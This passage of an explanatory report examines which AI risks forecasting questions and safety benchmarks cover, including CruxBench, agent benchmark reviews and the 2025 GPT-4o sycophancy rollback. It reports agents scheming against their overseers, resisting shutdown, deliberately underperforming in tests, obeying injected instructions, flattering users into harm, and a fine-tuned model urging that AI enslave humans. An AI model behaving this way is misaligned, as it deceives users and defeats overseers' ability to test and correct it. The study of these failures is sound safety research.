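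A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They tried to keep the interviewee's meaning and adjusted thresholds where the answer seemed too certain. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the experts' views gave their own rankings. The researchers used these quick judgements to choose a smaller set. In the main surveys, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating how likely a Yes was and how a Yes would change their forecast of extinction. They rated 13 of the 75 interview questions this way, along with ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

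Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Some of the scores were:

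| Question | Source | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, the vote, the internet, housing or jobs, or from moving freely | Interviews | 3.55% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has been seeking power | Interviews | 1.59% |
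| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Chess played by language models | Platforms | 0.00% |

The second question in the table is a real example of joining signs with "or". It resolves Yes if any one of its five conditions is met, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.

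These individual scores can't be added together, because one event can make another more likely. Seven of the superforecasters therefore also gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level if all four resolved Yes, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

The interview questions also covered different subjects from those on forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues sorted all 75 interview questions and 265 AI questions from the platforms into four categories. A question could belong to more than one category, so the figures are shares of all labels. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, accounted for 20% of the labels on interview questions and 12% on platform questions. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% and 7%. AI progress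 and investment made up a larger share of the platform labels (48% against 36%), as did social, political and economic matters (33% against 24%).

One of the researchers then looked for the interviewees' alignment ideas among the platform questions. Platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 ideas. Twelve were partly covered, twelve were mostly missing, and five had no counterpart. Only two of the platforms' alignment questions dealt with AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between what people who study AI risk worry about and the questions that platforms publish.

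### How well the result holds up

The ninefold difference rests on the opinions of eight people, and a single response sometimes accounts for most of a question's average. The question about AI systems cutting people off from money and votes averaged 3.55% of the maximum VOI, largely because it captured 25% for one superforecaster. Without that response, its average would be about 0.5%. The 2030 interview questions would still average several times the VOI of the platform questions, but the order among the interview questions would change. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

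That superforecaster's reasoning also shows how a rare sign can get a high score. The forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise the estimated risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Scenarios in which the event happens therefore made up half of the forecaster's total estimated risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, out of 0.1%). The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but would hardly change their risk estimates if it happened.

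The judgements weren't stable either. The same superforecasters had given their one-minute estimates about two months before the main survey, and for the 2030 questions the correlation between the two sets of VOI scores was only 0.03. The person who later gave 25% to the question about money and votes had first given it 1.8%. All the superforecasters had first given zero to a question about AI revenue that ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Some change is natural when people think for 20 minutes instead of one, and the researchers had edited a few questions in between, but a ranking of near-term questions that changes this much is a weak guide to which of them to ask. Scores for the later dates were much steadier.

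The experts were not typical either. The researchers recruited them through their own funder and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. The median expert in an earlier tournament put it at 3%. A less worried group might have suggested fewer questions about alignment and more about topics such as fraud or unemployment. The topic shares therefore show how the platforms differ from these experts, not how far the platforms fall short of covering the full range of risks.

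The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of the 13 had passed a filter designed to find informative questions, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't try to maximise VOI, so a deliberate search for it should do better. A stricter test would put a few hundred platform questions through the same filter and compare the questions that passed.

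The filter may have discarded good questions too. As a check, the researchers kept one 2030 question at random from those that both groups had ranked low. A separate group of 11 experts, each of whom rated only a few questions, ranked this question, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, second among the 2030 questions. These experts also disagreed with the superforecasters about the platform questions, ranking the popular one about machines matching human intelligence third out of 13, above most of the interview questions. The ninefold figure therefore describes only what the superforecasters found informative.

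The most basic difficulty is that these scores measure belief. VOI is high if a forecaster expects to learn a lot, and that expectation can be wrong. Several superforecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, which implied that a crux and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. The survey prompted them to correct this, but consistent answers can still be mistaken. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the participants as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030, to check whether they change their minds as they predicted. Even that would only show how well people predict their own reactions, not whether the events are early signs of extinction.

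The interviewers in this study asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, though some interviewees kept suggesting dramatic and unlikely ones. The question writers sometimes dropped conditions to make an event more probable. These choices resemble the limits in the Bosse pipeline and make sense for anyone trying to raise VOI, but as a result the study provides little information about unlikely warning signs.

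### Cruxes for people who disagree

The same institute ran a related project in 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 22 participants, half sceptical about the danger from AI and half concerned. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median sceptic's estimate of that probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

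One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

Apart from that, the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, both popular subjects for forecasts, were weak cruxes for both groups. A question can therefore be valuable to one audience and nearly useless to another, and averaging its value over both would hide this.

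The participants' answers implied that even one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5% when it resolved, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this is partly unavoidable, because if one near-term question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

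Much of the disagreement also concerned events long after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that can be answered by 2030 can do little to resolve this difference, which is another instance of the trade-off between rigour and relevance.

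The institute also suggests looking for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view. Such a list would include the signs that rank lowest by VOI.

### Testing AI models as question writers

Expert interviews are slow, and the scores in both projects came from people's own estimates. CruxBench, published by Dai and colleagues in September 2026, tries to avoid both problems by having AI models write the cruxes and using market prices in place of people's beliefs.

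The ultimate questions are 293 resolved Yes-or-No markets from Polymarket. For each, the researchers pick a 30-day period at random and give a model up to ten news articles from before it begins. The model must write one crux that will resolve within the period. A separate AI agent later searches the news to decide whether the answer was Yes or No and when it became known. The researchers then compare the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average in the 24 hours after it, p′. The crux's score is

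p′ log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a belief has moved. Its average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, equals VOI. For the ordinary crux in the earlier table, a Yes would move the forecast from 10% to 30%, a divergence of 0.222 bits, and a No would move it to 5%, a divergence of 0.024 bits. Since a Yes has a 20% chance, the average is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits, as before.

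Each crux resolves only one way, so the score of a single crux isn't its VOI. Luck can lower the score of a well-chosen crux, for example when the answer is an uneventful No, or raise the score of a poor one. Dai and colleagues therefore report only each model's average score. That average estimates VOI only if prices reflect beliefs, prices don't drift in a predictable direction, and the price movement around the crux's resolution comes from the crux. The researchers checked the second condition and found that later prices closely matched earlier ones on average, but the third is much harder to check.

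As a baseline, they calculated the average score for a randomly chosen moment in each period, since prices move even when nobody has asked a good question. They also used hindsight to find the largest price movement in each period, which gives an upper limit that no question writer could expect to reach.

| | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
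| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 |

More capable models wrote more informative cruxes. Across the eight models, the correlation between these scores and Epoch AI's index of general capability was 0.90. But only the first three beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the best of them reached about an eighth of the hindsight score. Newer models might do better, but they may have learned in training how these markets turned out, so a fair test would need questions that are still open.

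The ranking also depends on the choice of formula. When the researchers recalculated the scores using the fall in entropy, which has the same average in theory but tends to be noisier, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from eighth to fourth and GPT-5.4 fell from third to sixth. With these scores, no model was significantly better than random timing.

The price method can give very different scores to cruxes that differ only slightly in wording. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models wrote cruxes that an arrest would satisfy. When French police arrested two suspects, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and each of these cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's crux required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. It scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted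 to the arrests.

The other market was on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4 proposed asking whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting its activities. Llama 3.3 proposed asking only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both questions resolved on the day the group announced its return, and both scored 0.50 bits. But Llama's question would also have resolved Yes if the members had announced that they were splitting up. The price responded to what the members said, but the method gave full credit to a question about whether they would make a statement at all.

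Dai and colleagues also ran a test that relies less on timing. They gave three other AI models the cruxes and their answers, and asked for new forecasts of the ultimate questions. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and cruxes from all eight models improved it at least slightly. So the questions carry some information, though the forecasters received answers that nobody would have had at the time.

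CruxBench tests only one part of finding a missing question, because every ultimate question came from a market where people were already trading. The researchers began with 108,101 Polymarket markets and removed those on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with short-lived and thinly traded ones. They also dropped periods in which the price stayed within 10 percentage points of 0 or 100%. The instructions to the models discouraged cruxes whose answers were nearly certain. A model could get an excellent score without noticing a danger that traders had overlooked.

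### Questions nobody proposed

VOI can rank only the questions on a list, because someone has to name an event before anyone can estimate q, p₁ and p₀. Naming the event may not be enough, because forecasters who can't imagine how a failure would happen will put q close to zero, and a question about it will then score close to zero too.

The choice of ultimate question can hide failures in the same way. A crux about AI systems wrongly cutting off people's welfare payments might score nothing if the ultimate question is human extinction, however many people were affected. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Different cruxes might have ranked highest if that had been the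 ultimate question.

The uncertainty that known questions leave unexplained limits how much we could learn from missing ones, but it doesn't show whether any are missing. If the best crux on a list captures 6% of the maximum VOI, undiscovered cruxes don't necessarily account for much of the other 94%. Other cruxes on the list may explain part of it, though their scores can't simply be added together because the cruxes overlap. Some of the remaining uncertainty may also be about events that no question can settle before they happen.

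New questions have to come from somewhere else. In the conditional trees study, they came from the interviews, where several experts said that working through one date after another gave them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

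## What do AI safety test suites cover?

Published safety tests mostly cover harms with established names, and mostly involve short, controlled exercises. Two 2026 reviews support this, one of 210 AI safety benchmarks and one of 40 benchmarks for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). As with a crux, people can write a test only after someone has named what to look for. Testers can still leave out a named harm when they write the test items, choose the model's tools or decide how to score the results.

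### Where failure modes drop out

Yu and colleagues audited AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and described how it was built. The designers started with a taxonomy, or classified list, of harms from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. It was broader than earlier lists, and the most comprehensive of three older benchmarks that the designers compared with it covered only 71% of its detailed categories. But a list compiled from official documents contains only harms that some regulator or company has already written down.

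The next step is to write test items. AI models wrote most of the AIR prompts and people reviewed them. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. The same is true of 68% of the 210 benchmarks. A broad category can also hide gaps. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and acting out a story. A suite could include only story prompts in that category without changing its published list of harms.

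With agents, testers must also decide which tools to provide. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a test of scheming, in which an agent deceives people to protect itself or its goals. The rate of scheming fell from 59% to 3% when researchers removed one tool. Testers who had never provided that tool would have reported that scheming was rare.

Finally, a grader decides what counts as a failure. In AIR 2024, another AI model scores each reply 1 for a refusal, 0 for harmful compliance and 0.5 for anything ambiguous. Its scores agreed closely with human ones, but they measure only how far the tested model refused, so a model that refused to help someone in danger would score 1. Graders can also miss failures by checking only the final output. In AgentLeak, a benchmark in the agent review that measures whether groups of agents leak private data, such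 checks missed 41.7% of the violations. Many of the leaks were in messages between agents.

Coverage losses compound across the steps of building a test suite. Suppose a taxonomy includes 80% of the total risk, the test items represent 70% of that, and the tools and grader can reveal 80% of what remains. The suite then covers about 45% of the risk, even though no single step lost more than 30%.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

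To find their 210 benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They read papers in batches until new batches stopped revealing new methods, at about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark, a second reviewed the coding, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The results for the matrix of known and unknown risks were:

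| Quadrant | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | ToxiGen, which uses established prompts to measure toxic text |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which automatically alters known jailbreaks to find new ones |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL, which tests self-driving models on unfamiliar road scenes |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, which has language models play games with one another |

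Yu and colleagues say their counts indicate a trend and are not precise measurements, and the boundaries between categories are hard to apply. They describe jailbreak tests with fixed examples as typical known knowns and put JailbreakBench in that category, but they put HarmBench, a similar benchmark with a fixed list of harmful requests, among the known unknowns. Moving a few cases like these would barely change the first row but could easily change the last two.

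The search method probably also favoured known risks. Researchers who build a fixed test for a familiar harm usually call it a benchmark, while those who explore a model's behaviour without a set list often don't. The search also couldn't find tests that developers keep private. The 81% figure is therefore good evidence about published benchmarks, but much weaker evidence of how all testers spend their time.

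Yu and colleagues also report that only 72 benchmarks, or 34%, "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". This is more likely to be the share that clearly state what they leave out than the share that state which risks they test. The coding notes describe the item as whether a benchmark specifies the risks it does not cover, and the examples are mostly limitations, such as test questions that a model may have seen in training. According to the full coding table, many of the other 66% state in part what they leave out.

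### Can a benchmark test for unknown unknowns?

Designers can't list unknown unknowns in advance, so the label makes sense only for a benchmark that came out of an open-ended search or led to the discovery of a new kind of failure. Neither benchmark in the bottom row fits this description well.

The first is a 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues, who used a language model to write the test questions. Yu and colleagues credit it with discovering unexpected behaviour, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reused three of its tasks in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Each task tests for this already named behaviour by checking whether a model adopts the user's view on a question with no correct answer, such as a political one. Yu and colleagues' table lists the collection as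 a fixed set of single questions, like most of the known knowns.

Such tasks could still produce surprising results. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic as they grew larger and after they were trained to follow instructions, though one might have expected better models to be less easily swayed. But someone had already thought to test for sycophancy, so the finding doesn't show that the collection can detect failures nobody has listed.

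The second, LLMArena by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), measures skill. Fourteen models played seven games, including poker, noughts and crosses, an auction and the cooperative card game Hanabi, and received ratings based mainly on wins or points. Chen and colleagues found that the models were weak at teamwork and at working out what opponents were thinking, and that most of them bid too much in auctions. Yu and colleagues cite LLMArena as revealing spontaneous harmful behaviour and herding among agents, the example of an unknown unknown in their matrix, but Chen and colleagues don't report either among their results.

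In LLMArena, models played a party game called Undercover, in which one player has a different secret word from the others and must avoid detection. Only GPT-4 worked out that it was the odd one out, and it then changed its clues to hide this. A safety tester might have recorded this as an ability to deceive, but LLMArena counted it as good play. Open-ended environments can produce behaviour relevant to safety, but someone has to recognise it.

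One could reasonably recode both benchmarks, leaving the bottom row empty. That would strengthen Yu and colleagues' main point about the imbalance but remove their evidence that benchmarks can find unknown unknowns.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

The other review, published in May 2026, covers benchmarks that test how agents behave when they can take actions. Only two date from 2023, but there were 40 by March 2026. The reviewers sorted them by ten kinds of risk and distinguished primary coverage, where a benchmark is designed to test a risk, from secondary coverage, where some of its test cases incidentally involve one. A benchmark can have more than one primary risk, so the counts below add up to more than 40. The examples illustrate each risk.

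| Risk | Example | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | Agents collude to raise prices | 9 |
| Memory | An attacker plants false information in an agent's saved notes | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent emails private records to a stranger | 6 |
| Prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
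| Tool misuse | An agent pays the wrong account by mistake | 5 |
| Direct misuse | A user has an agent carry out a fraud | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | An agent breaks the law to meet a sales target | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | A household robot causes an accident | 3 |
| Robustness | An agent is safe with one wording of a task and unsafe with another | 0 |

Seven of the 40 benchmarks cover robustness, but only as a secondary topic. None of the 40 is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when a task is reworded, or whether an early mistake grows as the agent carries out a long plan. The reviewers think such failures may be among the most common in real use, but they have no incident data to confirm this.

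The first author assigned these labels alone. Three AI models then checked the entries for errors and suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but the reviewers warn that this figure overstates reliability because the models had seen the existing labels. The review's verbal ratings are even less reliable. Tool misuse is rated "high" and prompt injection "moderate", though each has five benchmarks.

Even accurate counts would overstate coverage, because benchmarks on the same subject often share the same limits. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run agents in an isolated test environment with a fixed set of tools. If only 30% of the risk from interacting agents could appear under those conditions, benchmarks with these limits could cover at most 30% of it, however many there were. None of the nine tests how an error might spread through a group of agents doing real work for a company.

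The six benchmarks devoted to memory have a similar bias, since all of them involve attackers who plant false or malicious content. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its conversation history and shortens it to a summary, which can delete an instruction such as "confirm before acting" even without an attacker. All three environment benchmarks use simulated households, so they don't cover damage to online services.

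The test environment seems to affect results a great deal. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real software in isolated containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks that offered an opportunity for it. ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools, reported failures 23.9% of the time even for the safest agent. The two used different tasks and models, so realism can't explain the whole gap. Testers still choose simpler settings partly because they save time. A test that takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu would take about eight hours to set up with real tools.

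### Low coverage within each risk

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, raised a similar concern in *The Evals Gap* (2024), before most of these benchmarks existed. Apollo argued that the tests available for any one danger could only "spot-check" it, because they covered only a few of the ways it might happen. One good suite could take a small team several months to build. Apollo also expected the gap to widen, since a more capable model can do more things and so needs more tests. Its evidence was informal, drawn from conversations with developers, governments and other testers.

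As a more direct check, the agent review ran 12 models on two prompt injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Both hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 12 models resisted every attack. On AgentDojo, at least 40% of attacks succeeded against every model, and all of them succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who ran only InjecAgent would have concluded that prompt injection was nearly solved.

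The 100% failure rate for three leading models could also be due to a faulty set-up. The reviewers think the failures were genuine, partly because the models ranked in a similar order across different simulated workplaces, but a fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same pattern. Either way, results on one injection test poorly predicted results on the other.

Tests of different dangers also ranked the models differently. The reviewers added a benchmark for direct misuse and one for agents that break rules to meet targets, then compared how all four benchmarks ranked the models. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on both added benchmarks but the safest on AgentDojo. With only 12 models and many tied scores, the comparison could have missed some real agreement.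 But the results don't support the hope that good behaviour on listed risks will carry over to unlisted ones.

Testing has expanded since Apollo wrote, especially for loss of control. All six benchmarks on autonomy and control date from 2025 or 2026. They include RepliBench, which has 86 tasks that test whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, and a shutdown study with more than 100,000 trials.

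Public benchmarks in general use changed more slowly. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them by the abilities and tendencies listed in a European code of practice for AI developers. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. But about 59% of the questions came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and another 30% from a test of social bias, so these results don't show that the missing topics were absent from all tests that existed in 2025.

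By September 2026, researchers were trying to connect specialised benchmarks to the broad dangers that regulators care about. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into scores for the code's main risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It links each benchmark to specific harms, and those harms to the broad risks. This makes scattered results easier to find, but a score for "loss of control" still depends on which behaviours the underlying benchmarks test.

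### Why tests can't anticipate every failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between what models do in tests and what they do in the world. It gives several causes, including that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. More and better benchmarks would therefore narrow the gap but could not close it.

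If testers wanted to check 50 harms in 10 styles of wording, 10 languages, 10 sets of tools and 5 lengths of conversation, they would need 250,000 items to test each combination once. That is more than 200 times the number of items in the dashboard above. They could test a sample of the combinations instead, but they would still need to have listed the right 50 harms.

Bengio and colleagues describe models that refused a harmful request in the present tense but complied when it was in the past tense. This shows how easily a test can miss a variant of a known failure. The harm itself was already known, and a tester who had thought of varying the tense could have caught the failure.

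Researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic, and those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A developer might make such a change to please users, see similar scores and have no reason to run further tests.

Some gaps exist because a full test would be dangerous. To find out whether a model can guide someone through every stage of making a weapon, testers might have to carry out some of the stages. They usually test safer substitutes and must then judge how much those reveal about the real task.

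Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. This problem affects tests for harms that the suites already cover. If a model hides an ability, even a well-chosen question gives a misleading result, so adding more questions of the same kind may not help.

### The case for fixed suites

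A fixed suite does make fair comparison possible, which may be why 89% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review use fixed data. If two developers each write their own tests, the one with the easier tests will appear to have the safer model. The agent review recommends that researchers agree on a common "anchor suite" of eight to ten benchmarks spanning all the risk categories. Researchers would have to build at least one of these first, since no existing benchmark is mainly about robustness.

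Fixed suites are also good for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a model has got worse at something the old version did well. Suppose a model fails 20 items out of 400, and the next version fails the same 20 plus 8 more. If the testers had used a fresh set of 400 items each time, a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be luck. With the same items, they can see that all eight changes were for the worse. If the new version were no worse, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. The testers can also read the eight items to see what went wrong.

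For this to work, everything else must stay the same too, or a change in the score may come from a change in the test. Yu and colleagues advise testers to record the exact instructions given to the model, the version of any AI grader and the random settings, because small changes in wording can alter the results.

A third advantage of covering fewer harms is that testers can examine each one in more depth. If a model passes all n items in a random sample of some type of request, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate for that type is below about 3/n. With 3,000 items, they could test 60 harms with 50 items each and show that each failure rate is probably below 6%. Or they could use all 3,000 on one harm and lower the limit to 0.1%. A 6% failure rate might be tolerable for rude language, but not for instructions to make a biological weapon.

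The main objection to fixed test suites is that they become less useful over time. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving safety. Prandi and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. A fixed suite also omits the same harms every time, so a developer can pass it for years while an untested harm gets worse. Testers can slow the first problem by keeping some questions secret and adding new ones in numbered versions, but this helps with the second only if someone identifies the missing harms.

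### When narrow coverage is reasonable

A narrow suite makes sense when its designers choose the harms by their share of the risk. In the earlier invented example of ten failure modes, a suite that tested only the two rare, severe modes would cover 20% of the modes but 60% of the risk. But designers need reasonably good estimates of probability and severity to choose this way, and they often don't have them for new kinds of harm.

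A narrow test suite is also easier to defend when its intended use is narrow. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. Because they limited it to one country and age group, they could use national survey data on how common each problem is and a clinical scale to judge severity. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, a GPT model and a Claude model each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for the GPT model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage, and the AI grader matched an expert's judgement on only 77% of a 30-item sample. Still, a broad benchmark with one prompt per topic couldn't have produced such an estimate.

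Designers can also omit a subject because someone else will cover it. The first *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel was going to examine the broader risks. They explain the change at the start of the report.

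A narrow test suite misleads people when they treat a pass as approval for any use. A developer who has tested a customer-service chatbot for abusive language and leaks of personal data may have covered most of that product's risk. If the developer later lets the same model issue refunds and edit customer accounts, the old results remain accurate, but most of the risk may now lie in actions that nobody tested.

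## Which AI failures and advances had no question or test?

People had described several of the AI surprises of 2025 and 2026 before they happened. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and endorsed some of their delusions. Researchers had been measuring this fault for years, but OpenAI's release tests didn't cover it. Forecasting sites had carried questions about AI solving famous mathematical problems since 2020, but some of the solutions came years earlier than forecasters expected. The best candidate for a failure that nobody had imagined is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to do one bad thing, and it began to behave badly in general.

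### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. Users soon reported alarming conversations. In examples collected by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea, endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and told another that they were "a divine messenger from God". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

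The update had passed through four kinds of checks, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes:

1. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, measured its skill at mathematics, coding and chat, as well as its personality.
2. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", in-house experts talked with the model and judged how it felt to use.
3. Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also at its answers to people asking about subjects such as suicide.
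4. In small A/B tests, a few users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

Offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version based on the favourable numbers despite these impressions, and a week after the release it called this the wrong decision.

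The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model's sycophancy could have raised its score.

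This coverage gap involved a risk that people had already identified. OpenAI's published rules for its models told them not to be sycophantic, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Georgetown Law also lists two public sets of test questions about sycophancy. But OpenAI's release process used none of this and had no test for sycophancy.

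An existing test might still have missed the problem. A model could pass by staying neutral on political questions like those Wei and colleagues used, and still congratulate somebody for stopping their medication. If so, adding such a test would not have closed the gap, because the test would have had the wrong form. Running the public tests on the April version would help to settle this. Georgetown Law lists the update's scores on OpenAI's internal measures among its questions for the company.

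The expert testers saw the first sign of trouble but didn't identify the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was sure that something was wrong. The public record doesn't show whether users or staff recognised the sycophancy first.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model later failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. The failures appeared during limited internal use, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards.

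### Emergent misalignment

People had discussed sycophancy long before April 2025, but emergent misalignment seems to have surprised even specialists. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), who described it in *Emergent Misalignment*, came across it while studying whether models can describe habits they learned in training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included statements that AI should enslave humans and suggestions of dangerous activities for a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's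 answers were misaligned.

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and those trained on the same insecure code very rarely did if the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on the examples showing an assistant that harms someone who trusts it, since flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

A standard safety benchmark could easily have missed this problem. The trained models still refused most harmful requests, so a test that scores refusals would have shown little change. The problem also appeared only after further training, which a developer's customers can often do themselves, so tests run only on the finished model before release would not have detected it.

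Before publishing, the researchers took the unusual step of checking whether other AI researchers had expected the result. They gave respondents a long list of possible experimental findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents rated the real findings highly surprising, especially the models' hostility towards people.

The survey is good evidence that specialists didn't expect the result, but it can't show that nobody had thought of it. Researchers already knew that narrow training could have wider side effects, because further training could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data looked harmless. The new finding was that training a model to write bad code could change its apparent attitude towards humanity. It is reasonable to count this among the failures that nobody had imagined, as long as the failure is described that specifically.

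### Mathematics: early questions and late forecasts

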